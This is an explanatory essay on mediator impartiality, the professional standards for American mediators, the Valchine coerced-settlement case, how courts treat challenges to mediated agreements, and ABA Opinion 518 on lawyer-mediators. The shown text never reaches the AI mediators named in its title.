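# Mediator impartiality and the duty to protect the parties: professional rules, the dispute over unfair agreements, and AI mediators

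## What does a mediator do, and how does the job differ from an advocate's or a judge's?

A mediator is an outsider who helps people in a dispute negotiate their own agreement but has no power to impose one. Landlords and tenants use mediation, as do divorcing couples, employers and unions, and neighbours at odds over noise. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), issued by the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, describe the mediator as an impartial third party who "facilitates communication and negotiation and promotes voluntary decision making". Professionals call this voluntary decision making self-determination, meaning that each party makes a free, informed and uncoerced choice about the process and the outcome.

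Joseph Stulberg's *The Theory and Practice of Mediation* (1981) breaks mediation into six elements. It is a non-compulsory procedure in which an impartial and neutral person, whom the parties have invited or accepted, helps them identify the issues that concern them all and design solutions they all find acceptable. Many courts now order litigants to attend a mediation session before trial, but the procedure is still non-compulsory in the sense that either side can leave without settling.

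A judge hears both sides and makes a decision that the state can enforce. An arbitrator also decides the dispute, but does so because the parties have agreed beforehand to accept the ruling as final. An advocate, usually a lawyer, does not decide the dispute and has a duty to advance one party's interests. Lawyers sometimes also represent several clients in the same matter, such as two friends setting up a company together, and then owe loyalty to each of them. A "third-party neutral" is anyone who helps resolve a dispute without representing a party, including mediators and arbitrators.

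| Role | Whom the person serves | Who decides | What the person may say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | All the parties, while representing none | The parties | Questions, information and doubts about a proposal, in joint or private talks; nothing that one party confided, unless that party consents |
| Arbitrator | No party; owes each a fair hearing | The arbitrator | Questions during the hearing, then a ruling; no coaching of either side |
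| Lawyer for one party | That party | The client, on whether to settle | Private advice on what is best for the client; argument on the client's behalf to everyone else |
| Lawyer for several parties | Every client equally | The clients | Advice to all of them; no help to one at another's expense, and usually no secrets between them |

A client can tell a lawyer almost anything, but tells a judge or arbitrator what helps the case. Stulberg argued that parties will tell a mediator their real priorities and the trades they would accept only if the mediator is neutral, cannot insist on an outcome and keeps confidences. If any of these conditions is missing, the parties start to hold back information, as they do with an opponent. The mediator's position is more delicate when a party has no lawyer, because the mediator may be the only professional in the room and does not work for that party.

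### One case from start to finish

In *The Appropriateness of Mediation*, Burns (1989) describes in detail a rent dispute he mediated. He was a law professor who had spent a dozen years as a lawyer for poor tenants.

In a labour dispute, the union or the employer usually asks for a mediator. In other disputes, Stulberg observed, people tend to call a lawyer or the police, so mediators often approach them, explain the process and leave them free to refuse. In Burns's case the tenant, whom he calls Julie, asked for the session. She had held back $200 of her $320 monthly rent to pay for vinyl flooring in two rooms. Her landlord, "Maureen", who had recently bought the building, handed Julie a five-day notice ending the tenancy before they sat down.

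At the first meeting, which was joint, Burns explained the procedure and set one rule, that nobody interrupts. Julie was angry about a phone call to her workplace, in which Maureen had told her she had no power over anything in the apartment. Maureen wanted some control over the changes tenants made. When Maureen began to cross-examine Julie and read out the penalty clause of the expired lease, Burns broke in and asked her to describe how she saw the situation.

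He then met each woman alone, in a private meeting called a caucus. A mediator may not tell one party what the other said in caucus without the speaker's permission. Maureen wept during her caucus. She had borrowed money to meet her mortgage payment because another tenant was $800 behind, and she felt she was losing control of the building. She also said she would offer Julie a new lease at $400 a month.

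Burns used the caucuses to go over each side's alternative to agreement, meaning what that party could expect if the talks failed. A party needs some idea of this to judge an offer sensibly. Maureen's alternative was a court case, and Burns went through the cost and delay with her. Julie brought up the subject herself, asking whether a landlord could raise the rent by any amount once a lease had run out. Burns said yes, unless the increase was discriminatory or in retaliation for complaints to the building authorities, so Julie learned that the law would do little for her if she walked away.

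Back in joint session, Burns summed up what each woman cared about and sketched a possible settlement. He concedes that this "was not quite neutral", because a fair summary of what people want lends those wants some legitimacy. Maureen had brought a written agreement, and in the discussion that followed she softened its terms. She dropped the late fees, asked only for the difference between the $200 and what the flooring would have cost her to lay ($40 a month for two months), and moved the rent dates to fit Julie's pay cheque. Julie got four days to decide about the $400 lease, and if she turned it down, her deposit would cover her last month. Once both sides sign an agreement like this, it normally binds them like any other contract.

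### Why a neutral is not a bystander

Stulberg wrote his 1981 article in reply to Lawrence Susskind, an expert on environmental disputes who wanted mediators to be accountable for the fairness of the results. Stulberg argued in part that people mistake neutrality for inactivity. He listed seven functions of a mediator, including catalyst, whose mere presence changes how the parties behave, and educator, who learns each side's constraints well enough to explain to the other why it will not change its position.

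As a translator, the mediator restates one side's proposal in terms the other side can bear to hear. In Stulberg's example, an angry man demands that the "young hoodlum" next door not play his stereo from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. The mediator presents this to the young man as a proposal that he be able to play it every day from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. The neighbour gives up nothing, and the young man hears a permission instead of an insult.

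The mediator also expands the parties' resources, for example by finding research data or getting them a meeting with the governor. As the bearer of bad news, he prepares a party in private for a rejection so that the talks survive it. As an "agent of reality", he makes a party face the fact that it will not get what it is asking for. He is also a scapegoat, because a negotiator who has to sell an unpopular deal to her own members can blame him for it.

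A mediator's impartiality comes under the most pressure when acting as an "agent of reality". In an example based on Stulberg's own labour cases, a union asks for five more days of vacation while the employer wants longer hours. In caucus, the mediator points out to the union that 21 of its 33 members already have 33 days off in a 240-day work year, that the employer will hardly move, and that the union might do better to trade the demand for a leave day after Thanksgiving that members would make up later. The union may think the mediator has changed sides. As a safeguard, Stulberg lets the mediator tell a party that the other side will not accept a demand, but not that the demand is unreasonable or unfair.

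A mediator can also influence the parties more subtly, through the order of the agenda. If the mediator takes the easy items first, the parties reach a series of small agreements that they would lose if the talks collapsed, so each agreement gives them another reason to stay. This is a good deal of influence for someone with no authority, and mediators disagree sharply about how far to use it.

### What mediation is for

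Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher who also worked as an arbitrator, gave the classic statement of mediation's purpose in a 1971 article, *Mediation: Its Forms and Functions*. He thought mediation more commonly helps the parties create the rules they will live by, and he disagreed with the view that a mediator merely persuades people to follow rules that a judge would order them to follow. He identified mediation's central quality as "its capacity to reorient the parties towards each other" by helping them reach a new and shared perception of their relationship. *Beyond Forms, Functions and Limits* (2015) connects this view to Fuller's broader belief that social order grows out of people's dealings with one another. *Lon Fuller's Influence on the Debate over Mediator Orientations* (2021) treats the article as a major contribution because it distinguished mediation from the other ways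 of resolving disputes.

Burns had Fuller in mind when he wrote up his case. Once the terms were mostly in place, Julie asked Maureen whether she knew how hard it was to be poor. Both women were embarrassed, but Burns believed that the setting had led them, as decent people, to consider each other more fully than a court would have. He also saw a limit, since Maureen had a mortgage and a building full of other tenants and had to decide how far she could take Julie's situation into account. Fuller's account suits people who must go on dealing with each other better than it suits two strangers arguing over the bill for a car crash, who have little relationship to reorient.

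### Impartial, neutral, fair

Impartiality concerns the people in a mediation, while neutrality concerns the outcome, though writers on mediation often use the two terms interchangeably. The *Model Standards* define impartiality as freedom from favouritism, bias or prejudice. A neutral mediator has no stake in the content of the agreement and does not push for particular terms.

*Must a Mediator Be Neutral?* (Stulberg, 2012) gives an example of a mediator who is impartial but not neutral. A tenant has paid no rent for two months because the landlord painted her walls white when, she says, they had agreed on dark blue. In most American jurisdictions that is no defence, and a judge would rule for the landlord. A mediator might instead help them reach an agreement in which the tenant buys her own blue paint, the landlord may repaint at her expense six months before the lease ends, and the landlord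 forgives the unpaid rent. Or the mediator might announce that everyone knows the rules, the tenant must pay, and only a payment plan is left to discuss. A mediator who does this is still impartial, since she would say the same to any tenant in that position and has nothing against this one, but she is not neutral, because she has decided what the outcome should be.

Fairness can likewise be procedural or substantive. Procedural fairness is about how the parties are heard, informed and able to choose, while substantive fairness is about the terms they end up with. In Burns's case, each woman spoke without interruption and had time alone with the mediator, and Julie had four days to think, all of which bears on procedural fairness. Whether $400 was a fair rent for that apartment is a question of substantive fairness, and Burns did not give an opinion on it.

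The relationship between the two kinds of fairness depends on whether a standard outside the mediation determines the right answer. Stulberg borrows from the philosopher John Rawls. When two children share a cake, we know in advance that equal slices are fair, and letting one cut and the other choose is a good procedure because it produces them. A criminal trial is also meant to reach a result we can define beforehand, convicting the guilty and freeing the innocent, but it sometimes fails. In what Rawls calls pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard, and a result is fair because a fair process led to it. If the law already defines the fair settlement, a mediator need only be impartial in steering people towards it. Stulberg thinks this describes a settlement conference, and that mediation should leave the parties room to agree on terms the law would never have imposed.

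### From labour disputes to a common code

*Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators (2005)*, a 2006 note in the *Ohio State Journal on Dispute Resolution*, dates the formal start of American mediation to 1913, when the Department of Labor was founded. For the next half century, mediation was used mainly in disputes between unions and employers. Baruch Bush's *Staying in Orbit, or Breaking Free* (2008) traces its spread to the urban unrest of the late 1960s, when labour mediators and community activists tried it in racial conflicts in the cities. In Rochester, New York, in 1971, a mediator named Bill Lincoln stood in the street with police, firefighters and Black community leaders and worked out how the fire crews could go in without being shot at.

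Neighbourhood centres for smaller disputes came next, and there were roughly 140 by 1981. Most of their cases came from courts, prosecutors and police, who did not want them back. The centres said they let people settle their own differences, but early researchers found that the mediators were often directive and sometimes coercive.

Mediation entered family disputes through divorce. As states stopped requiring proof of fault, parents still had to settle custody, and a court fight over who was the fitter parent would have revived the bitterness that the reform was meant to end. By 1981 mediators were also handling disputes over dams and water plants. Courts took up mediation in earnest in the 1990s to manage their caseloads, and in 1998 Congress required every federal district court to authorise mediation or a similar procedure in civil cases.

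As mediation grew, it raised unsettled questions, such as whether a mediator could take a larger fee from one side than the other, or ever had to report something heard in confidence. The professional rules for lawyers gave limited help, partly because many mediators were not lawyers and partly because the rules assumed a lawyer representing a client against an opponent. In 1992 the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association's dispute resolution section and the Society of Professionals in Dispute Resolution formed a joint committee, which drew on existing state codes and produced the first *Model Standards* in 1994. Several states adopted the text or used it as a template. The sponsors or their successors revised it in 2005. Stulberg, the committee's reporter for the revision, later regretted that it requires mediators to be impartial but not also neutral.

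### The hard case

Stulberg changes the example so that the tenant who owes two months' rent has stopped paying because her apartment has no heat or hot water. That would typically give her a legal ground for paying less. Suppose she has no lawyer and does not know this, but the mediator does. Afraid of eviction, she offers to pay the full amount by Friday. The landlord accepts, and she is about to sign. The mediator has given both of them equal time, favoured neither, pushed for no outcome of her own and kept every confidence. A court can refuse to enforce an unconscionable agreement, meaning one that is extremely one-sided or was obtained very unfairly. But this agreement may well fall short of that, and no judge will look at it unless somebody sues.

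## What do professional standards require of an impartial mediator?

Before the tenant without heating signs, the mediator has to work out whether any rule requires intervention. The US rules with the widest scope are the 2005 *Model Standards*, which apply to "persons mediating in all practice contexts". They have no legal force until a court or other regulator adopts them. The drafters warned that, even without adoption, courts might treat them as a standard of care, meaning the level of competence a professional must reach to avoid liability for negligence. A statute, court rule or agreement between the parties may override a Standard it conflicts with, but the mediator should still follow the others.

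In the Standards, "shall" marks a practice the mediator must follow, while "should" marks one that is highly desirable and may be left undone only for very strong reasons and after careful thought. The nine Standards are not listed in order of importance, so self-determination does not take priority over impartiality just because it comes first.

### Free choice, and what a mediator cannot guarantee

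Standard I requires a mediator to conduct the mediation on the principle of self-determination. The parties choose the mediator, have a say in the design of the process, decide whether to take part or withdraw, and decide the terms. Under the standard, a mediator "cannot personally ensure that each party has made free and informed choices", but should, where appropriate, make the parties aware of the importance of consulting other professionals.

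The concession is realistic because a mediator may see the parties for only a few hours, hears only what they choose to tell her, and has no right to search their papers. To check whether a tenant understands her legal position, the mediator would also have to form her own view of it, and sharing that view comes close to giving legal advice. But the Standards define a choice as self-determined only if it is informed, and a mediator can satisfy this clause by recommending a lawyer the party cannot afford, which may leave the party uninformed.

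Standard I also forbids a mediator to undermine a party's self-determination "for reasons such as higher settlement rates, egos, increased fees", or because of pressure from court staff, programme administrators or the media. A mediator who pressures a reluctant party to improve her own success rate plainly breaks this rule. The rule is less clear about a mediator who pressures a party for that party's own good, since every reason listed is either self-interest or outside pressure.

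A mediator may also need to balance the parties' control over the mediation against her duty to conduct a quality process. If two exhausted people want to continue until two in the morning, for example, she has grounds for ending the session.

### Favouritism, conflicts and fees

Standard II requires a mediator to decline a case she cannot handle impartially, and to withdraw if she loses her impartiality partway through. She should not let a party's background, values, beliefs or "performance at a mediation" affect how she treats them, so a party who rambles, sulks or tells an obvious lie is entitled to the same treatment as one who is pleasant. She should not accept gifts that raise a question about her impartiality, although she may accept something trivial, such as a cup of tea, where refusing would offend local custom.

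A mediator must also avoid conduct that gives the *appearance* of partiality, which is often harder than being impartial. Suppose the mediator takes the tenant aside and urges her to see a lawyer before Friday. The mediator may feel no favouritism, but the landlord will probably see her as helping the other side. If she instead tells both parties in joint session that people often take advice before signing, she follows the "should" provision in Standard I with much less risk of breaching Standard II, though the hint may be too general for the tenant to act on.

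Standard III covers conflicts of interest, which arise when a mediator's involvement with the subject of the dispute, or any past or present relationship with a participant, reasonably raises a question about her impartiality. She must make reasonable inquiries and disclose what she finds as soon as practicable, and she may continue if every party agrees. But if the conflict might reasonably be viewed as undermining the integrity of the mediation, she must withdraw even if all the parties want her to stay. The duty continues after the session, so a mediator who helps settle a business dispute in March should consider carefully before taking on one of the companies as a client in April.

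Under Standard VIII of the *Model Standards*, a mediator shall not charge in a way that impairs her impartiality, and should not agree to a fee that depends on the result or the size of the settlement. A mediator who charged 2 per cent of the settlement would earn $2,000 if the parties agreed on $100,000, $6,000 if they agreed on $300,000, and nothing if they went to court. She would have a financial interest in a settlement, and in a high one, which would put her on the claimant's side. This rule is as close as the *Model Standards* come to requiring neutrality about the outcome, though they present it as a rule about impartiality. The parties may pay unequal shares as long as this does not affect how she conducts the mediation, so an employer may pay the whole bill for a dispute with a worker who has no money.

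### A fair process, with no test for the terms

The word "fairness" appears only once in the *Model Standards*, in Standard VI, which requires mediators to conduct the process in a way that promotes "procedural fairness", safety, participation, party competency, mutual respect and several other qualities. More specific clauses explain what this involves.

A mediator must not knowingly misrepresent any material fact or circumstance. She should also promote honesty between the participants, but the ban covers only her own statements. For example, she may not tell a tenant that the law requires full rent whatever the state of the heating if she knows this is false. The text has no rule requiring her to correct a tenant who already believes it.

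If a party has difficulty understanding the process, the issues or the options for settlement, the mediator should explore the reasons and look for adjustments that would let that person take part, such as an interpreter, a slower pace or a second session. The drafters seem to have been thinking of parties who have trouble understanding, and it is a stretch to apply the clause to someone who understands everything said but does not know the law.

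A mediator may provide information that her training or experience qualifies her to provide, but only if doing so is consistent with the other Standards. She should also keep her role distinct from other professional roles, which matters a great deal for mediators who are lawyers, since they must also follow a second set of rules. So she may be free to explain to both sides, in general terms, how the law treats unheated apartments, but no clause requires her to.

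Under the Standards, a mediator who learns of domestic abuse or violence between the parties must also take appropriate steps, up to ending the mediation. She may take the same steps if someone is using the mediation to further a crime, and she must act if a participant's conduct, including her own, jeopardises conducting the mediation in line with the Standards. A mediator determined to help the tenant might invoke this last ground, arguing that a landlord who knows about the broken boiler and insists that the full rent is due has made an informed choice impossible. That argument depends on the landlord's conduct, and it fails if he says nothing misleading and merely accepts a generous offer.

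None of these occasions concerns the terms themselves. A mediator can satisfy every "shall" in the 2005 text and preside over a lopsided bargain.

### Divorce mediators have stricter rules

Family mediators have had their own standards since 1984. The latest version is the *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025), which the Association of Family and Conciliation Courts (AFCC) developed with the Family Law Section of the American Bar Association (ABA). A task force of mediators, lawyers, academics, court programme directors and mental health professionals worked on it for three years and considered comments from nearly 65 people and organisations. Like the 2005 text, it has no legal force unless a court or regulator adopts it. Both texts use "shall" and "should" in much the same way, but the 2025 text uses "shall" more often where the weaker party is at risk.

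| Matter | 2005 general standards | 2025 family standards |
|---|---|---|
| Informed choice | Mediator should, where appropriate, point out the importance of consulting other professionals | Mediator shall structure the process so that the parties have enough information to decide |
| Pressure to settle | Mediator shall not undermine self-determination for reasons such as settlement rates or fees | Mediator shall never pressure parties into settlement |
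| Domestic abuse | Mediator shall take appropriate steps once aware of it | Mediator shall screen each party, separately and in confidence, before seeking consent to mediate, and keep watching for signs throughout |
| Conflict of interest | Parties may agree to continue after disclosure, within limits | The same, but the parties must sign an informed written waiver |
| Fee that depends on the result | Mediator should not accept one | Mediator shall not accept one |
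| Terms of the agreement | No provision | Mediator should consider ending the mediation if the agreement looks unconscionable or unsafe |

The task force separated informed decision-making from self-determination and gave it its own Standard. The separation matters because a person can choose freely without being well informed. Under the new Standard, the mediator shall facilitate the safe and accurate disclosure of information. She should allow time for the parties to consult lawyers, financial experts, friends or religious figures, tell them that an independent lawyer should review any agreement before they sign, and offer them time to think it over. She may share information within her expertise, but shall not give legal advice.

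The mediator must first meet each party alone to ask whether anything stands in the way of full participation, such as abuse, poor literacy, financial pressure or having no lawyer. If only one party has a lawyer in the room, the mediator should consider the disparity in power, and may pause the session, bring in a support person or end the mediation. A divorcing woman who was about to give up a share in her husband's pension, not knowing that she had a claim to one, would have several chances to find out, unlike the tenant. If the husband had concealed the pension, the mediator would have another ground for stopping, because withholding information needed for an informed decision is one of the listed grounds.

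The drafters explain in a commentary why they emphasize abuse. An abuser can use mediation to keep controlling a former partner through intimidation or emotional manipulation, and the partner may then agree to things out of fear. The definition of domestic abuse therefore includes economic pressure and patterns of isolation and control as well as violence. Private screening takes place at the start because a mediator who waited until someone mentioned an assault would miss much of this.

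Two provisions involve the family mediator in the content of the agreement. The first concerns parenting plans, which set out where children live and who decides what. The mediator "shall facilitate" plans that protect the physical safety and psychological wellbeing of the parents and the children. The obvious reason for going further here than in a rent dispute is that the children will live under an agreement they did not negotiate.

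The other provision, the ground for termination in the last row of the table, is cautiously worded. Under it, a mediator "should" suspend or terminate the mediation in circumstances that "may include" a reasonable belief that the agreement is unconscionable or unsafe. Unconscionable is a much harder test to meet than unfair. A poor bargain, or one that a judge would have improved by a few thousand dollars, does not qualify. The clause also gives the mediator no power over the terms. If she withdraws, the parties can sign the same document without her, although a judge will still see it if it is a divorce settlement that needs court approval.

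The family standards have wide but incomplete support. In 2025 they were endorsed by AFCC, the Association for Conflict Resolution, the Academy of Professional Family Mediators and the councils of two sections of the American Bar Association (ABA), Family Law and Dispute Resolution. The task force's reporter, Donna Erez-Navot, wrote that July that the ABA's policymaking body, the House of Delegates, would consider them in February 2026. The ABA's *2026 Midyear Meeting Daily Journal* (2026) lists 32 items for the House's session on 9 February, but the family standards are not among them, and they were still not ABA policy after that meeting. The House met again on 3 August, and the early votes reported in *ABA To Assess Aggressive BigLaw Campus Recruitment* (Sawicki, 2026) were on other subjects.

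Approval by the ABA House of Delegates would not turn the standards into law, but it can help them gain wider use. The ABA approved the previous family standards in February 2001, according to *An Introduction to the Model Standards of Practice*, and North Dakota's court rules include them as a supplement.

### What changes when a court writes the rules

Florida's Supreme Court issues rules for certified and court-appointed mediators, and a board can discipline those who break them. Mediators who are unsure how the rules apply can ask an ethics committee. According to The Florida Bar, the committee's more than 100 advisory opinions are not law, but mediators may rely on them in good faith.

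In *Vitakis-Valchine v. Valchine*, a Florida appeal judgment, Stevenson (2001) quotes the state's main rules for mediators as amended in 2000. A mediator must assist "the parties in reaching informed and voluntary decisions" and must not make substantive decisions for anyone. She must not coerce or improperly influence a party, or knowingly misrepresent a material fact. The committee that annotated the rules considered any conduct improper if it compromises a party's "basic right to agree or not to agree". These rules are close to the *Model Standards*, except that Florida's ban on coercion applies whatever the mediator's motive.

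Florida also prohibits mediators from offering a personal or professional opinion about how the court in which the case has been filed will decide it, which the *Model Standards* do not mention. The court has sent the parties to the mediator, who may well be an experienced lawyer, so a party who hears from the mediator that he will lose is likely to believe it. An earlier version of the rule let mediators point out *possible* outcomes. A mediator could say that judges sometimes reduce the rent on an unheated apartment, but could not predict that this judge would.

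### The Valchine divorce

The case in which Stevenson quoted those rules was about what happens when a mediator breaks them. In August 1999 a Florida court sent a couple to mediation after at least a year and a half of divorce proceedings. Each had a lawyer, and the wife's brother also attended. The mediator put the two sides in separate rooms and went back and forth for seven or eight hours. The mediation produced a 23-page agreement covering alimony, bank accounts, retirement savings, the husband's federal pensions and the embryos the couple had frozen during fertility treatment. The wife wanted to keep the embryos, but the agreement recorded that she had "reluctantly agreed" to let the husband dispose of them.

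A month later she asked the court to set the agreement aside. She testified that the mediator had told her the judge would never let her have the embryos and would order them destroyed, and that he would tell the judge it was her fault if the talks failed. She said he had also told her she could sign now and still object to particular terms at the final hearing. On her account, he said that she had no right to the pensions, which were worth only about $200 a month, and that fighting for them would cost at least $70,000, although neither of them knew the pensions' current value. Near the end he told everyone they had five minutes to finish because his daughter was leaving for law school. She and her new lawyer later calculated that she had come out about $34,000 short, not counting the pensions.

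If her account was true, the threat to blame her was coercion, the assurance that she could object later was a misrepresentation, and the remarks about the embryos were the kind of prediction that Florida's rules forbid. But Florida contract law generally lets a person who signed under duress set aside the contract only if the other party applied the pressure. The courts accepted that neither the husband nor his lawyer had pressured her or known of any misconduct by the mediator.

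The appeal court made an exception for court-ordered mediation. Stevenson wrote that a mediator in such a case is "no ordinary third party" and in effect acts as the court's agent. It would be unconscionable for a court to enforce an agreement that its own agent had obtained through coercion or other improper tactics, so a judge may use the court's inherent power to protect its own processes and cancel the agreement. The wife had to show that the mediator substantially violated the rules and that the violation led to the settlement. No lower court had decided whether her account was true, so the appeal court sent the case back.

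*The Irony of Mediator as Problem Maker* (Tetunic, 2018) reports how the case ended. The trial court did not find misconduct that justified overturning the agreement. The Florida Mediator Qualifications Board then heard a separate complaint and reprimanded the mediator in writing in 2006. Its panel found clear and convincing evidence that he had given his own legal opinion on how the court would decide the case and on the fate of the embryos. It was also concerned about the length of the session and the lack of breaks. In 2008 a court granted the husband's motion to enforce the embryo clause.

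The wife lost even though the mediator broke a rule on the subject she cared about most. The two outcomes are compatible because a disciplinary board needs to find only a breach, whereas a court that cancels an agreement must also find that the breach was substantial and caused the settlement. But these outcomes leave an injured party with little. A reprimand punishes the mediator without compensating the party, and a claim for damages was unlikely to succeed because Florida's statute gave mediators in court-ordered cases the same immunity as a judge.

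### How other courts respond

Litigants who challenge mediated agreements in court rarely succeed. Tetunic found that courts usually treat a mediated agreement as an ordinary settlement and ask whether the parties made a binding contract. They seldom ask whether each party exercised self-determination, although mediators' codes make that the central question. Contract law allows hard bargaining between opponents, and many judges are just as tolerant of pressure from the mediator.

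In a Texas case, the parents of a boy whom police had shot dead sued over his death and settled in mediation. They later alleged that the mediator had forced them to settle by warning that they would be ruined if they refused. Their lawyer told the court that the mediator must have said some 40 times that they had no chance. In 1998 the federal judge said he was "perplexed" that they had signed without being sure, and criticised them for trying to upset the settlement. A state court then enforced it. The president of a local mediators' association said publicly of the case that what some people might consider "a little bullying" was just part of how mediation works. That view conflicts with both Florida's rules and the family standards.

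A challenge to a mediated agreement usually fails if the challenger had a lawyer present. In 2002 a federal appeals court held that a party whose lawyer was in the room cannot rely on a mediator's estimate of a claim's value if the estimate rests on an easily checked fact. In 2013 a Florida appeal court restored an agreement that a trial judge had set aside. The woman who challenged it had complained that the mediator would not let her take the document home to study over the weekend, but she had a capable lawyer. Under the 2025 family standards, a mediator should offer that kind of pause.

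The challengers who won mostly relied on law unrelated to mediators' ethics. In a 2009 Tennessee case, a mother seeking unpaid child support dealt with a man who claimed to be a mediator connected with the court. He was a friend of the father and had no certification. He persuaded her to dismiss her lawyer and told her that no court would award more than $8,750. The court found that the father knew of at least some of the deception and set the agreement aside for fraud. If the man had been honest about his connections but given the same advice, he would have breached several ethical rules, and Tetunic thinks the mother might have had no remedy. In 1997 a federal court in New York refused to enforce an age discrimination settlement because the worker had not had a reasonable time to consider it, as a statute required.

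Confidentiality is another obstacle, because the promise of secrecy that lets people talk freely to a mediator can also stop a court from hearing what the mediator said to them. The Uniform Mediation Act, a model law for American states, has an exception that covers attempts to set an agreement aside, and some states have their own exceptions. Others have none, so a party there may have good evidence of coercion and be unable to use it. Tetunic proposes a limited exception for misconduct, but recognises that a person who regrets a settlement could publicly accuse a blameless mediator in the hope of escaping it.

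The *Valchine* exception is also narrow because it covers only court-ordered mediation, so a couple who hire their own mediator cannot use it. Nancy Welsh, a law professor whom Tetunic cites, suggests that courts should ask whether the mediator exerted undue influence, an easier test to meet than coercion, because parties trust a mediator much as they would a professional adviser. *Mediator Liability 23 Years Later* (2023) reports that courts elsewhere in the common-law world occasionally revoke an agreement after a mediator has behaved badly, and argues that they should also hold substandard mediators negligent. The standards of care would come from past cases, customary practice and codes of conduct. The 2005 *Model Standards* warned mediators to expect this use of the code.

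The tenant without heating would have a weaker case than any of these litigants. Her mediator made no threats or predictions and had no hidden friendship with the landlord. At most, the mediator failed to recommend a lawyer, which the 2005 text says mediators "should" do. A judge looking for a substantial violation that led to the agreement would find only that the mediator kept quiet, and no "shall" in the text required the mediator to speak.

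## What may a lawyer say and do when acting as a neutral?

Many mediators are lawyers, and if the tenant's mediator is one, she has a second set of rules to follow. State courts write the rules for American lawyers, mostly by adapting the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, and a lawyer who breaks them can face discipline. Most of the Model Rules concern how lawyers treat clients, or treat other people on a client's behalf, so they do not bind a mediator, who has no client. The association's *A Lawyer's Duties to Avoid Misleading Communications* (2025), usually called Opinion 518, sets out the rules that still apply. Rule 2.4 covers lawyers who serve as neutrals, Rule 1.12 covers the work they may take on afterwards, and Rule 8.4(c) forbids lawyers to engage in dishonesty, fraud, deceit or misrepresentation, even outside legal practice.

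JAMS, a company that supplies mediators and arbitrators, describes Opinion 518 in *Truth, Confidentiality and the Case for Mediation* as the first ABA opinion to apply the conduct rules directly to lawyers serving as mediators. ABA opinions are advisory, but a disciplinary board or a party suing a mediator may rely on them.

### Explaining whose lawyer she is not

The two paragraphs of Rule 2.4 have the same wording in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 2.4* (2015) and the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Lawyer Serving As Third Party Neutral* (2007). A lawyer serves as a third-party neutral when she helps two or more people "who are not clients of the lawyer" resolve a dispute or other matter between them. She must tell any unrepresented party that she does not represent them. If she knows or reasonably should know that any party misunderstands her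 role, including one who has a lawyer, she must also explain how a neutral differs from a lawyer who represents a client.

According to the official comments to the rule, confusion is a serious risk when people have no lawyer. Someone who spends an afternoon telling a lawyer private things and getting sensible answers may easily come to think of her as "my lawyer". The comments advise that telling people she does not represent them is enough for those who use mediation often, but that first-time users need more information. They may also need to be told that the attorney-client privilege, which lets clients keep conversations with their lawyers out of evidence, does not apply. Mediation has its own confidentiality rules, which vary by state.

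Opinion 518 adds that it is prudent to give the parties a chance to discuss what this means, unless they are "sophisticated consumers of mediation services". Fisher (2025), in *Lawyers and Third-Party Neutrals*, notes that the opinion does not define the term and guesses that a company that mediates regularly would qualify.

The ABA could have adopted a much fuller rule. *Model Rule for the Lawyer as Third-Party Neutral* (Menkel-Meadow and Plapinger, 2002) reported a proposal by a commission sponsored by Georgetown's law school and the CPR Institute for Dispute Resolution. The proposal would have required lawyer-neutrals to be impartial, to take special care that unrepresented parties had an adequate chance to be heard, and to make reasonable efforts to determine that the parties agree of their own volition and "knowingly consent to any settlement".

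That last duty might have helped the tenant, since she can hardly give up a defence knowingly if she has never heard of it. But the drafters' comment describes the duty mainly as a safeguard against coercion, and adds that the rule does not make the neutral the guarantor of a fair or just result. Rule 2.4 contains none of these duties, so a lawyer who explains her role properly complies with it.

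### Working for one of the parties later

A mediator may learn things about a party that no opposing lawyer could find out. For example, a builder might tell her in caucus that he will run out of cash in June. If the talks fail and the homeowner asks her a month later to sue the builder, Rule 1.12 lets her take the case only if all the parties to the mediation give informed consent. Fisher adds that the rule also bars a neutral from negotiating for a job with a party or a party's lawyer in the matter.

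If the mediator is disqualified, so are the other lawyers in her firm, unless the firm promptly screens her from the case, gives her no part of the fee and notifies the parties in writing. The 2002 proposal was stricter. It would have barred her colleagues from taking the same case even with a screen, and it would have barred the mediator from acting against the builder in a different dispute without his consent if she had learned his secrets. Its drafters were worried about "settlement facts", such as a party's solvency or plans, which may be irrelevant in court but very useful to an opponent.

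### "This settlement is in your best interest"

Opinion 518 says that a lawyer-mediator should not tell a party that the mediator is acting to achieve the party's best interest, or that a proposed settlement serves that interest. The party might rely on the statement as if it came from their own lawyer. The opinion describes the mediator's job as helping the parties resolve their dispute "regardless of where the interest of a party may lie". The mediator may still give truthful information that helps a party decide whether a settlement is in their best interest, or even makes the answer obvious.

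Ellen Waldman, a law professor who writes about mediation ethics, welcomes most of the opinion but not this part. In *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518*, Waldman (2026) writes that she always thought her job was to help both parties reach an outcome better for each than leaving the decision to a court. She thinks the opinion reduces the mediator to a "dispute settlement functionary" and assumes that one side's gain must be the other's loss. If two neighbours both want to stop paying lawyers and start speaking to each other again, a mediator who says that a settlement is good for both may well be right.

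The ban also overlaps with Rule 2.4, because a mediator who has properly explained that she is nobody's lawyer has already addressed the misunderstanding. But a party may forget that explanation six hours later, when the mediator, an experienced lawyer he has come to trust, tells him the deal is good for him. She has also heard only what he chose to tell her, and may want to close the case. The ban does little harm when a party has his own lawyer to ask, but more when he has nobody else.

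### Legal information, predictions and advice

Opinion 518 lets a mediator provide legal information and discuss how a court might see the case, but she should avoid anything a party might take as legal advice. If an unrepresented party asks for advice, she should explain her role again and suggest that he consult a lawyer. A mediator who advises a party risks creating a lawyer-client relationship with that party, which is incompatible with being neutral.

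Under the opinion, a mediator may predict how a court is likely to rule, but should not state or imply that a party should therefore settle. In Waldman's example, the mediator may say that damages would probably fall between $250,000 and $500,000, but may not add that, given the cost and stress of a trial, it is in the party's best interest to accept $400,000.

A scenario in the American Arbitration Association's *Taking ABA Ethics Opinion 518 for a Test Drive* shows how little can separate a permitted opinion from prohibited advice. A man without a lawyer is suing his former employer for disability discrimination. The mediator, a former judge, tells him in caucus that she is not his lawyer and that only he can decide. She then says that, based on her 35 years on the bench, she thinks he will probably lose the employer's motion to dismiss, and she tells him the employer has offered $10,000.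 The article concludes that this is likely permissible because she never tells him to settle. If he asks whether he should take the money, she may not say yes. It is much less clear whether she may reply, "Well, if I thought I was going to lose..."

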